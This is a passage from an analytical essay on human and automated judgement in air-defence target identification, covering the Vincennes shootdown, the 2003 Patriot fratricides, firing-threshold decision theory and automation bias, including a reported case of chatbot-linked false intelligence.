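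The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, correctly judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly from its lack of fighter radar signals and partly from experience of earlier flights. Two of the frigate's crew recalled identifying it as a "Haj flight", the sailors' name for the regular service from Bandar Abbas. The comparison is not quite fair to Rogers, since the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the frigate was not in a gunfight. But Rogers had already taken tactical command of the Sides, and its crew's opinion never reached him.

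The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single report would have been decisive, and pointed out that even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could have attacked. The timing partly supports both views. Before anyone reported a descent, Rogers had announced that he would fire, which suggests that he already believed in the threat. But he had also held fire at 20 miles, so he may still have been open to doubt when the false reports arrived, about 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

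Crowe's defence of Rogers has a weakness that goes beyond this case. He wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and argued that an attacker might use a civil IFF code or fly along an airway as a disguise. The crew also knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off. Each point is true, but together they mean that the airliner could not have cleared itself by behaving like an airliner.

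Knowledge from outside the sensors helped Petrov and misled the crew of the Vincennes. Petrov had a definite idea of what an attack would look like and noticed that the alarm did not match it. The crew expected an attack, and everything that did not fit one still had a hostile explanation. An officer who cannot name any observation that would suggest the threat is not real has probably stopped using the evidence.

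### American fighters lost in 2026

Fighter pilots, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, can sometimes fly close enough to identify an aircraft by sight. Two incidents in the 2026 war with Iran suggest that this does not always prevent them from firing on the wrong aircraft, although much about the incidents remains unclear.

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives the official account of the March incident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, published within days, adds details from people familiar with the case. For the December incident, Pitas and Lang's *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported the military's first public explanation, and Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*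 (2026) quoted it at greater length.

| | Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2 March | F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Official account | Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian attacks. All six crew survived. | The pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and survived. This finding is preliminary. |
| Reported by unnamed sources | At least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. | None |
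| Unclear in these accounts | Whether the F-15Es' IFF was on, and what the attacker saw | Whether a weapon hit the jet, and what kind of aircraft targeted it |

A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Kuwaiti case was "perplexing". Procedure calls for pilots to check IFF first and, if they get no friendly reply, to identify the other aircraft by sight. The former pilot thought it hard to mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft, and inferred from the crews' survival that someone had fired a small heat-seeking missile from behind. One expert's deduction does not establish what happened.

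An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so Kuwaiti forces, like the crew of the Vincennes, had fresh reason to expect an attack. The early accounts do not show whether that expectation caused the mistake.

The loss of the F-16 is even weaker evidence. It went down after Iran had launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces, in what Central Command called a "highly dynamic" environment. In its statement, Central Command did not say whether the other aircraft had a crew or whether software had suggested the target. Until the full investigation establishes these facts, the loss cannot count as evidence for or against human judgement.

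### A false report about a Chinese ship

On the Vincennes, anyone who doubted the F-14 label could have checked the altitude and speed recorded for the same track. A written report may include no such data to check it against. One example is the false intelligence that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war, which CNN revealed in September 2026.

*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, who said the intelligence had described the cargo as components for nuclear weapons. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) adds that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess information about the cargo. These are all versions of CNN's report, so the episode has not been officially established. Keating notes that CNN did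 not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light.

A summary can hide an analyst's doubts from a commander. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a crate on a ship came from a certain factory. If it did, there is an 80% chance that it holds a certain part, and if it holds that part, an 80% chance that the part is for a weapon. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A chatbot asked for a summary might write that the ship "is carrying weapons components", and the commander would not see how uncertain the evidence is.

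Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel sure of an assessment and harder to see where the information came from.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but the public accounts do not show that the analyst had contrary evidence or a fair chance to find any. The commanders who prepared the operation had full authority to refuse but, as far as anyone has reported, nothing in the text to make them hesitate. Someone had to go back to the original information about the cargo to find the mistake.

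### Who answers for the decision

Even if a navy could prove that its software made fewer wrong identifications than its officers in ambiguous cases, many people would still want an officer to decide, so that someone could answer for the deaths if the decision was wrong. Software cannot take responsibility as Ramos did when he immediately told a superior that the order to fire in Afghanistan had been his decision and his responsibility.

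Having a person decide whether to fire does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable in a way the victims' families would recognise. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action over the 290 deaths. Crist issued one non-punitive letter of censure, to the air-threat adviser, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

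That leniency is defensible, because punishing people for honest mistakes under fire may be unjust and could make the next crew hesitate over a real missile. But if officers will not be punished for such mistakes, they have to answer for their decisions in some other way, such as by explaining them to an inquiry that can establish the facts. The Vincennes inquiry could establish the facts largely because Aegis had recorded the events that the crew misremembered.

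It also matters who has to explain what happened. *Machine Failing* points out that the 153-page official report never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Investigators who look only for the person who turned the firing key will overlook the display's designers.

An officer who switches on automatic fire can answer for choosing that mode, and a commander can answer for the conditions under which the weapon fires. This weakens the accountability argument for human approval of every shot, but that argument still rules out using a weapon when nobody has accepted responsibility for what it may hit.

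### When a threat is both fast and ambiguous

A contact that is both fast and ambiguous gives a commander no safe choice, because its speed is a reason to let the machine fire and its ambiguity is a reason to wait for a person. Flight 655 was much slower than a missile, but Rogers still could not have waited much longer without adding to the risk. Holding fire until the aircraft was five miles away would have gained him about 47 seconds. By then he would have been close to losing the chance to use his long-range missiles, one of the ship's Phalanx guns was out of order, and a real F-14 might already have been near enough to attack. A missile flying at 900 metres per second would cover the same five miles in about ten seconds.

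Crowe argued that a captain in this situation has to act on the weight of the evidence, because combat does not allow time to resolve every contradiction. This protects the ship, but it leaves the pilot of the other aircraft to prove that it is not hostile, and the pilot may not know that anyone is asking for proof. The former pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine put the burden on the attacker, saying that even an aircraft with its transponder off must show hostile intent before anyone fires. That rule suits a fighter pilot who can move closer and look, but a ship's crew that followed it strictly might not see hostile intent until a missile had been launched.

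Ramos would judge autonomous weapons by where they are used, accepting that they may work over the open ocean and in orderly airspace but not in close combat on the ground. The Vincennes case is a problem for that division. Twelve civil air routes crossed the southern Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in one week. The airspace was orderly, and the airliner was where it belonged. But it was unclear what the aircraft was and what it would do, and this would have been unclear even in an empty sky.

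Kania argues that direct human control may sometimes be impossible, as in fast cyber operations, and that engineers will then have to build safeguards in advance. One suggestion is a kind of circuit breaker that stops an exchange from escalating. In air defence, a breaker that halted firing after one engagement could prevent a second wrong shot, but it would not prevent the first.

Fogarty proposed making the situation less ambiguous before anyone had to decide whether to fire. He wanted airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before they crossed the Gulf, so that American ships would presume them harmless. They would then be flying above most of the aircraft that worried captains. The plan would need the cooperation of airlines and governments, and an enemy could exploit it by attacking from above 25,000 feet. But it would reduce the ambiguity itself, which a faster computer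 or a calmer officer cannot do.

Some contacts will remain ambiguous until there is no time left to decide. If neither the crew nor the software has evidence that distinguishes an attacker from an airliner, giving the decision to a person does not make it more accurate, and whoever decides must risk either shooting down an airliner or letting an attacker through.

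## Weighing a wrong shot against a missed threat

In decision theory, the way to weigh a wrong shot against a missed threat is to set a firing threshold, the lowest probability of a threat at which firing does less harm, on average, than holding fire.

### The firing threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real threat, C_wrong the harm done by a wrong shot and C_missed the harm done by a missed threat. Firing does harm only if the track is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_wrong. Holding fire does harm only if the track is hostile, so its expected cost is *p* × C_missed. Firing is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first, which happens when

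*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a missed threat is four times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold for firing is a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance that the track is a threat. A crew that follows this rule will fire at some tracks that are probably harmless. At the threshold, it accepts four wrong shots for every threat it stops. A navy that finds this intolerable has to give wrong shots more weight.

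The threshold also depends on the weapon. If releasing chaff by mistake does a hundredth as much harm as a wrong shot, the threshold for chaff is about 0.25%. An unreliable interceptor has a higher threshold because firing it prevents less harm. If it stops only half the threats it is fired at, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

James Ralston of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, worked out the same kind of rule for air defence in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999). He used invented penalties that made firing on a friend the worst error. With those penalties, a crew should call a track hostile only when it is at least 90% sure. The gap between 20% and 90% comes entirely from the penalties assigned to the errors.

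### What an alarm means when threats are rare

The crew still has to estimate *p*. Suppose an alarm goes off for 99% of threats and for 2% of harmless tracks. A threat is then 49.5 times as likely as a harmless track to set it off, so by Bayes' rule an alarm multiplies the odds that a track is a threat by 49.5.

During a raid in which 1 track in 100 is hostile, the odds that a given track is hostile are 1 to 99 before the alarm. The alarm raises them to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%, and if a missed threat is four times as bad as a wrong shot, the crew should fire. In a sky crowded with friendly aircraft, where 1 track in 4,000 is hostile, the same alarm raises the probability to only about 1.2%, and the crew should hold fire. With this weighting, the alarm justifies firing only if at least 1 track in about 200 is hostile.

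The crowded sky resembles the one over Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board called this a "4,000-to-1" ratio of friendly to enemy.

That ratio counts flights, but a battery deals with radar tracks. Several batteries could observe the same aircraft, each more than once. Sixty batteries were deployed, and the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions", so even a very unlikely failure had many chances to happen. If one observation in a million led to a wrong shot, two million observations would produce two on average. Patriots did fire on coalition aircraft in two incidents. The invented alarm, with its 2% error rate, would have gone off for 820 of the 41,000 flights, so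 the real system was much better at telling friend from foe, but it still made fatal mistakes.

The rate of 1 in 4,000 does not apply to every track. Few objects fall as steeply and as fast as a ballistic missile, and a far larger share of those that do are hostile. The crew needs the rate for tracks like the one on its screen, but it must not count the same evidence twice. If the object's speed set off the alarm, the crew cannot also use that speed to justify a higher starting rate.

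According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, as heavy missile attacks would require, but the crews met threats at a much lower rate. The Board recommended more operator control, safe return corridors for aircraft, and repairs to the military IFF system, which had "performed very poorly". In Ralston's invented figures, 40% of friends and 90% of enemies give no IFF reply, so a missing reply multiplies the odds of a threat by only 2.25. A track with a 1% chance of being hostile would rise to 2.2%.

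Ralston then combined IFF with sight, a sensor that recognises types of aircraft, and reports over a data network. If all four point to an enemy, they multiply the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 270. When 90% of aircraft are friendly, his weighting of the two errors requires the evidence to multiply the odds by at least 81. Only the strongest combinations qualify, so the defence declares 13% of enemy aircraft hostile. When 99% are friendly, the same weighting requires a factor of 891. No combination reaches that, so the best rule under his weighting is never to engage. Ralston suggests that this could happen after several days of a successful campaign against the enemy's air force.

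A confidence score can mislead operators when hostile targets are rarer in the field than they were in testing. In a hypothetical scenario in Small Wars Journal (2025), software flags a convoy as hostile with 92% confidence, and operators with seconds to decide accept it. If that figure came from tests where half the convoys were hostile, but only 1 in 100 is hostile where the operators are working, the same evidence gives about a 10% probability that the flagged convoy is hostile.

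### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a person then checks each alarm and is right 90% of the time, on both threats and harmless tracks, with errors independent of the alarm's. An answer of "hostile" multiplies the odds that the track is a threat by nine, and "harmless" divides them by nine.

During the raid, the check moves the probability of a threat from 33% to either 82% or 5%. These fall on opposite sides of the 20% threshold, so the crew should follow the checker's result. Without the check, the crew fires at every alarm and two in three targets are harmless, an expected loss of 0.67 per alarm. With the check, the expected loss falls to 0.20, of which 0.07 comes from wrong shots and 0.13 from threats that the checker mistakes for harmless tracks.

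In the crowded sky, the check moves the probability from 1.2% to either 10% or 0.1%. The crew should hold fire in both cases, so the check alone cannot change the decision. If a second, independent check also came back "hostile", the probability would reach 50% and the crew should fire.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a general method for deciding whether a person or a machine should respond to a possible failure. The method uses the rates at which each one misses real failures and raises false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit from right ones, and how common failures are. The table applies this method to the invented alarm and checker, and adds two options. Each row covers 100 real threats, and the loss counts a missed threat as 4 and a wrong shot as 1.

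| Who must say "hostile" before the crew fires | Missed threats | Wrong shots in the raid | Loss in the raid | Wrong shots in the crowded sky | Loss in the crowded sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm | 1 | 198 | 202 | 7,998 | 8,002 |
| The person | 10 | 990 | 1,030 | 39,990 | 40,030 |
| Both | 10.9 | 19.8 | 63 | 799.8 | 843 |
| The crew never fires | 100 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Relying on the alarm alone works better than relying on the person alone in both settings, but it isn't the best choice in either. During the raid, the crew does best to fire only when the alarm and the person both identify a threat. In the crowded sky, the crew does best not to fire at all on this evidence, even though it then misses every threat.

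A checker has limited time, so the crew needs to know which tracks are worth checking. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes software with two thresholds that decides cases outside them automatically and sends those in between to a person. If a wrong shot is weighted 1 and a missed threat 4, the crew with this checker should hold fire without a check when the probability of a threat is below 2.7%, fire without one when it is above 69%, and ask the checker about everything in between. The check is most valuable at 20%, where firing and holding fire are equally bad.

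### What waiting costs

A check takes time, and some interceptors will then leave too late. During the raid, 30% of alarms are real threats that the checker confirms. If the delay wastes a fraction *d* of the intercepts that would otherwise have worked, it adds 0.3 × 4 × *d* to the loss, which becomes

0.20 + 1.2*d*

The loss with a check stays below 0.67, the loss without one, as long as *d* is less than about 39%. A crew that would lose half its intercepts by waiting should fire on the alarm alone.

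Most delays are less drastic because the crew loses only its second shot. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping a missile, so that two shots stop 91% of missiles. A check that leaves time for only one shot still lowers the expected loss per alarm from 0.79 to 0.56.

Whether a person or a machine should decide can therefore change as the deadline approaches. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, mathematically analyzes an engine alarm during take-off. The pilot can abort up to a critical speed, beyond which the aircraft must continue. The alarm can be false, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and there may be only a second or two to act. By comparing expected losses, Inagaki proved that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below the critical speed, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot might hesitate.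 In between, the answer depends on the situation.

The same reasoning supports automatic fire late in the decision window, but only in the raid. A crew with no time to check should fire in the raid, where 33% is already above the threshold, and hold fire in the crowded sky, where 1.2% is below it.

### When two opinions are really one

The check helps because the person and the alarm make different mistakes. If the checker reads the same faulty display that set off the alarm, they are as likely to answer "hostile" after a false alarm as after a true one, so the probability that the threat is real stays at 33%. A checker who agrees with every alarm out of habit, even with a perfect display, also takes up the crew's time without giving them any new information.

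Errors may also partly overlap. Suppose half of the false alarms come from a fault that also misleads the checker. During the raid, an answer of "hostile" then raises the probability of a real threat to 45% instead of 82%, and the expected loss is 0.50 instead of 0.20. The crew can tolerate losing only 14% of its intercepts to the delay. If the shared fault causes more than 78% of the false alarms, following the checker does more harm than firing at every alarm, because the checker still rejects some real threats and catches few false alarms.

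A mediocre source of evidence can therefore be more useful than an accurate one that repeats what the crew already has. Ralston added three mediocre sources to the original four: whether an aircraft obeys the airspace rules, where it took off, and whether it has done anything hostile. With the defence set to declare half of all enemy aircraft hostile, the share of friendly aircraft it wrongly declared hostile fell from about 1% to 0.2%. The improvement depended on the new sources being uncorrelated with the old ones. Ralston warns that reports from a data network may not meet this condition, since they can come from earlier sightings by similar sensors.

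Independence also does little good if people combine the evidence badly. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked volunteers to judge whether random-dot pictures had more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how two judges might pool their opinions. The volunteers came closest to the two least efficient models and fell well short of the best. One inefficient model settles every disagreement by coin toss, and a crew that did this during the raid would lose half the benefit of its check.

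A navy also has to count both wrong shots and missed threats when it tests its checkers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that if false alarms aren't penalized, a checker can catch every error by rejecting everything. An officer who vetoed every shot would prevent every wrong one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which treats the two errors separately, to people who oversee AI.

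### Objections to counting costs

But nobody knows these probabilities. Ralston concedes that it is impractical to measure how well each sensor works in every condition, and suggests that a panel of experts could fill the gaps. A single probability may also hide how little evidence supports it. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argues that automated identification should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the operator. A 50% chance of a threat might mean that strong evidence points both ways, or that there is no evidence. Looking for evidence makes more sense in the second case.

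But a crew may not need an exact figure. With the invented alarm and checker, it should follow the checker's answer whenever the share of hostile tracks is between 1 in 23 and about 1 in 1,800. A commander who can say only that the rate is between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500 still knows to follow the checker, though not whether to fire on the alarm alone. A crew that refused to estimate probabilities and considered only the worst possible outcome would do worse. It would fire at every track, because a missed threat is counted as four times as bad as a wrong shot.

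Many people will object more strongly to the weights assigned to each error, which put the lives of an airliner's passengers and a warship's crew on one scale. Ralston accepts that setting these weights will always involve subjective judgement. Some effects are also hard to quantify. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, notes that fear of killing friendly forces has itself restricted tactics, especially the use of fighters and air defence missiles in the same area.

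In the table, the person acting alone misses more threats than the alarm and also fires more wrong shots, so the alarm is better however the two errors are weighted. Choosing between the alarm alone and requiring the person and the alarm to agree involves a trade-off. During the raid, requiring agreement prevents 178 wrong shots but lets through about ten more threats. Someone who prefers the alarm alone must therefore believe that a missed threat is more than 18 times as bad as a wrong shot. The calculation makes this judgment explicit but cannot show whether it is right.

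The law forbids some shots that a comparison of the likely harms might favour. A crew may not choose to attack an aircraft it knows to be an airliner, however valuable the target beside it. Uncertain cases are harder. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, supports the Pentagon's view that commanders may act on a good-faith assessment of the information they have, and that some doubt does not always rule out an attack. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) question the habit of treating the certainty the law requires as a single threshold.

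The 20% threshold permits firing at a track that is probably harmless, which goes well beyond firing with "some doubt". One way to respect the law is to set a minimum probability of threat for firing, regardless of the losses assigned to a wrong shot and a missed threat. Suppose, for illustration, that a commander may fire only when a threat is more likely than not. During the raid, the alarm alone would no longer justify a shot, and holding fire would bring an average loss of 1.33 per alarm. The check reduces this loss to 0.20, so it would be worth having even if the delay wasted 94% of intercepts. A stricter legal standard therefore makes good evidence more valuable and gives a navy more reason to pay for it.

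Finally, an enemy that learns a crew never fires in a crowded sky has a reason to attack there, and the estimate of 1 in 4,000 will soon be out of date. The crew can prepare by deciding in advance to fire on a confirmed alarm once the estimated rate passes 1 in 1,800, and on the alarm alone once it passes 1 in 200.

An enemy that learns to avoid the alarm is harder to prepare for. Suppose it copies airliners well enough that only half of its attacks set off the alarm, while harmless tracks still set it off 2% of the time. An alarm remains strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a threat by 25. But silence now only halves those odds, where before it divided them by 98. A crew that still treats silence as proof of safety will miss half the attacks.

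## When human supervisors do not catch the machine's errors

A second opinion on an alarm helps only if the person giving it is paying attention, knows what is happening around the ship and is in practice. Automation makes all three harder. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper that most later work on the problem builds on. Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people are poor at watching, and that they lose skill at a task once a machine does it for them.

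### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Vigilance, the ability to keep looking for something that rarely happens, fades quickly. Bainbridge cited laboratory research in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An air-defence watch lasts for hours. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the Patriot system, adds in *Patriot Wars* that automation often gives operators less to do but more to look at, because a complex system has more parts to monitor. In 2004 the general in command at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

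Understanding a system's limits does not prevent its supervisor from becoming distracted. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested its Autopilot in 2016. The software drove so smoothly that McNeill became absorbed in emails and calls and missed his exits.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them and what is likely to happen next. An operator who identifies each aircraft by hand builds this awareness while working. An operator who watches software do this sees the same labels, but may not remember which aircraft took off when, or know why the software called one of them unknown. Researchers call this operator "out of the loop". Hawley reports considerable evidence that such operators are slower to notice and respond to problems.

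Skill fades over months and years. In 2009, ice made the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off over the Atlantic. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, did not recognise the stall amid many warnings, and crashed. Kahn and colleagues note that automation had made stalls uncommon, and that investigators and analysts worried it was eroding pilots' skills.

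Air-defence operators get even less practice at catching dangerous mistakes. If their system makes one such mistake in every 5,000 hours of watch, an operator who stands 200 six-hour watches has only about a one-in-five chance of seeing one. Simulators can help, but Hawley warns that extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most, are the hardest to train for.

Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what is happening before taking over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The destroyer's officer in the earlier example had 71 seconds to deal with a slow missile and 16 seconds for a fast one.

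### How Patriot came to fight in automatic mode

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the firing logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

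When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each engagement. The Army remained largely confident in the system despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley says it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. He had warned of trouble in a 1992 working paper, an early version of *The Human Side of Automation*. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

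### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, so the battery's operators believed it was heading for them.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the mistake. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), summarising the British Board of Inquiry, report that the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment, which sends the encrypted military reply, had a fault the crew did not know about. A Mode 4 reply would have stopped Patriot from classifying the aircraft as a threat. The board also found problems with Patriot's classification system.

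The operators had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to the British inquiry as quoted in *Machine Failing*. In that minute they would have had to doubt the classification, find evidence against it, and judge that evidence strong enough to risk their own lives on. Their training gave them little reason to doubt it. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. Hawley says the Army's position before the war was that crews should trust the system without question.

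The battery's mode is less certain. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot, but they do not say which. The Tornado shootdown is more likely to be one of these than the later F/A-18 shootdown, because Gadsden and Outteridge describe the Tornado's attackers as launching the missile in self-defence, while Hawley places the F/A-18 shootdown in automatic mode. If the Tornado was one of these cases, the operators had full authority over the decision to fire and approved a shot at a mislabelled aircraft.

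### The standby order and the F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

Pilots had begun to protect themselves from the Patriots. On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar but hurt no one. *Machine Failing* quotes a pilot who was relieved both that no one had died and that the Patriots had one fewer radar to target aircraft with.

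About a week later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and already had a target, so the first available launcher fired.

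The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by hitting it. While searching for the ballistic missile, the seeker instead detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot. An IFF query could not have corrected the original error, because no aircraft or missile was there to reply.

The standby rule required a human action before anything could fire. On Sheridan's scale, it seemed to move the battery from level six, where the machine fires unless someone stops it, to level five, where it needs approval. But an order to get ready also gave that approval, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. By contrast, when the crew of the destroyer Coontz put a missile on its launcher in 1987, they could still decide later whether to fire.

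Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, so the director had one more chance to stop the engagement. An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18, since the system had identified the target as a ballistic missile, and says they did what the Army had trained them to do. His defence is persuasive about the seconds after launch but less so about the order itself, because a person supervising automatic weapons needs to know what mode they are in. Yet the standby rule was only days old, and it had given a familiar order a new and lethal effect.

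After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. That made another wrong shot less likely, but Hawley says there is often too little time to ask permission to fire at an incoming ballistic missile. He thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was luck that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

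### Poor training or poor software

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "de facto fully automated". The operator may have to press a button before anything fires, but if they cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, they will press it every time, and the machine in effect decides. American policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems. Hawley says nobody clearly defined the phrase, and that in practice it could mean little more than having a person at the console.

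But Hawley does not think training can fully solve the problem. After 2003 the Army added more oversight of firing decisions, trained operators on incidents like the shootdowns and taught them how to question the system's classifications. Even so, similar mistakes kept appearing in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as planned. Hawley is no longer sure what an "adequately trained" supervisor would be, and thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

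*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. The Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed Patriot in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, construction and testing, which engineers call a waterfall. Soldiers had little say until near the end, when changes were expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing controls. He also argues that developers miss some hazards because they do not know how crews will use the system, and that others go uncorrected because testers find them too late. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

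Ding's clearest example is a threat missed in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the system's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. More alert operators would not have helped much, since there was no wrong label for them to question.

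The Tornado shootdown also fits Ding's theory well. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's IFF problems had already shown up in training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system, but that may be too pessimistic. Operators who knew that Patriot confused aircraft with anti-radiation missiles would have had a reason to use the minute they had differently. The Army could have told them about the problem in an afternoon, without changing any software.

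The software explanation is only partly convincing for the F/A-18. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks were hard to foresee, and no development process could have tested a standby rule that commanders invented during the war. Better design could still have helped, for instance by warning the director that "ready" would fire a missile.

Ding and Hawley disagree less than they seem to. Both blame the one-way development process, but Ding relies on Hawley's research and on an interview with him, so their agreement on that point is not independent. Ding also describes a success, the software for planning flights out of Kabul in 2021. Its developers had built it with constant feedback from users, and when it struggled with the load, they repaired it within 12 hours. But users have much less to report about a wrong classification that appears once in thousands of hours than about software that stops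 loading, which planners notice at once.

### Patriot and Aegis

In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. The two systems have nearly the same automatic functions, so the comparison is mainly about each service's habits and rules.

| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
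|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | By hand, or in an automatic mode | By hand, or under separate rules that the crew can switch on one at a time |
| Firing without approval | Possible in automatic engagement mode | Possible under a setting called Auto-Special |
| Preferred practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode |
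| Training | "Rote drills" and quick reactions | Manuals warned that equipment such as IFF could fail |
| Best-known failure | Crews followed wrong classifications in 2003 | The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data in 1988 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's procedures can be biased towards the machine or the human, and that either bias can lead to error. The evidence for the Army's bias is good, because its guidance and training both encouraged crews to act as they did. The evidence for the Navy's bias is weaker, because the manual Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, and so cannot show how that crew had learned to treat the system. A cruiser also has many more people to share the work than a Patriot battery, regardless of either service's attitude to automation.

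The manual also shows that scepticism about equipment does not necessarily make a crew more careful. It warns sailors that a missing IFF reply may be due to a fault and tells them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time is short, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a crew that followed this advice would fire despite doubting its IFF.

### USS Gettysburg

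Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was there to protect. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. A year later the Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report, which several news outlets have quoted at length.

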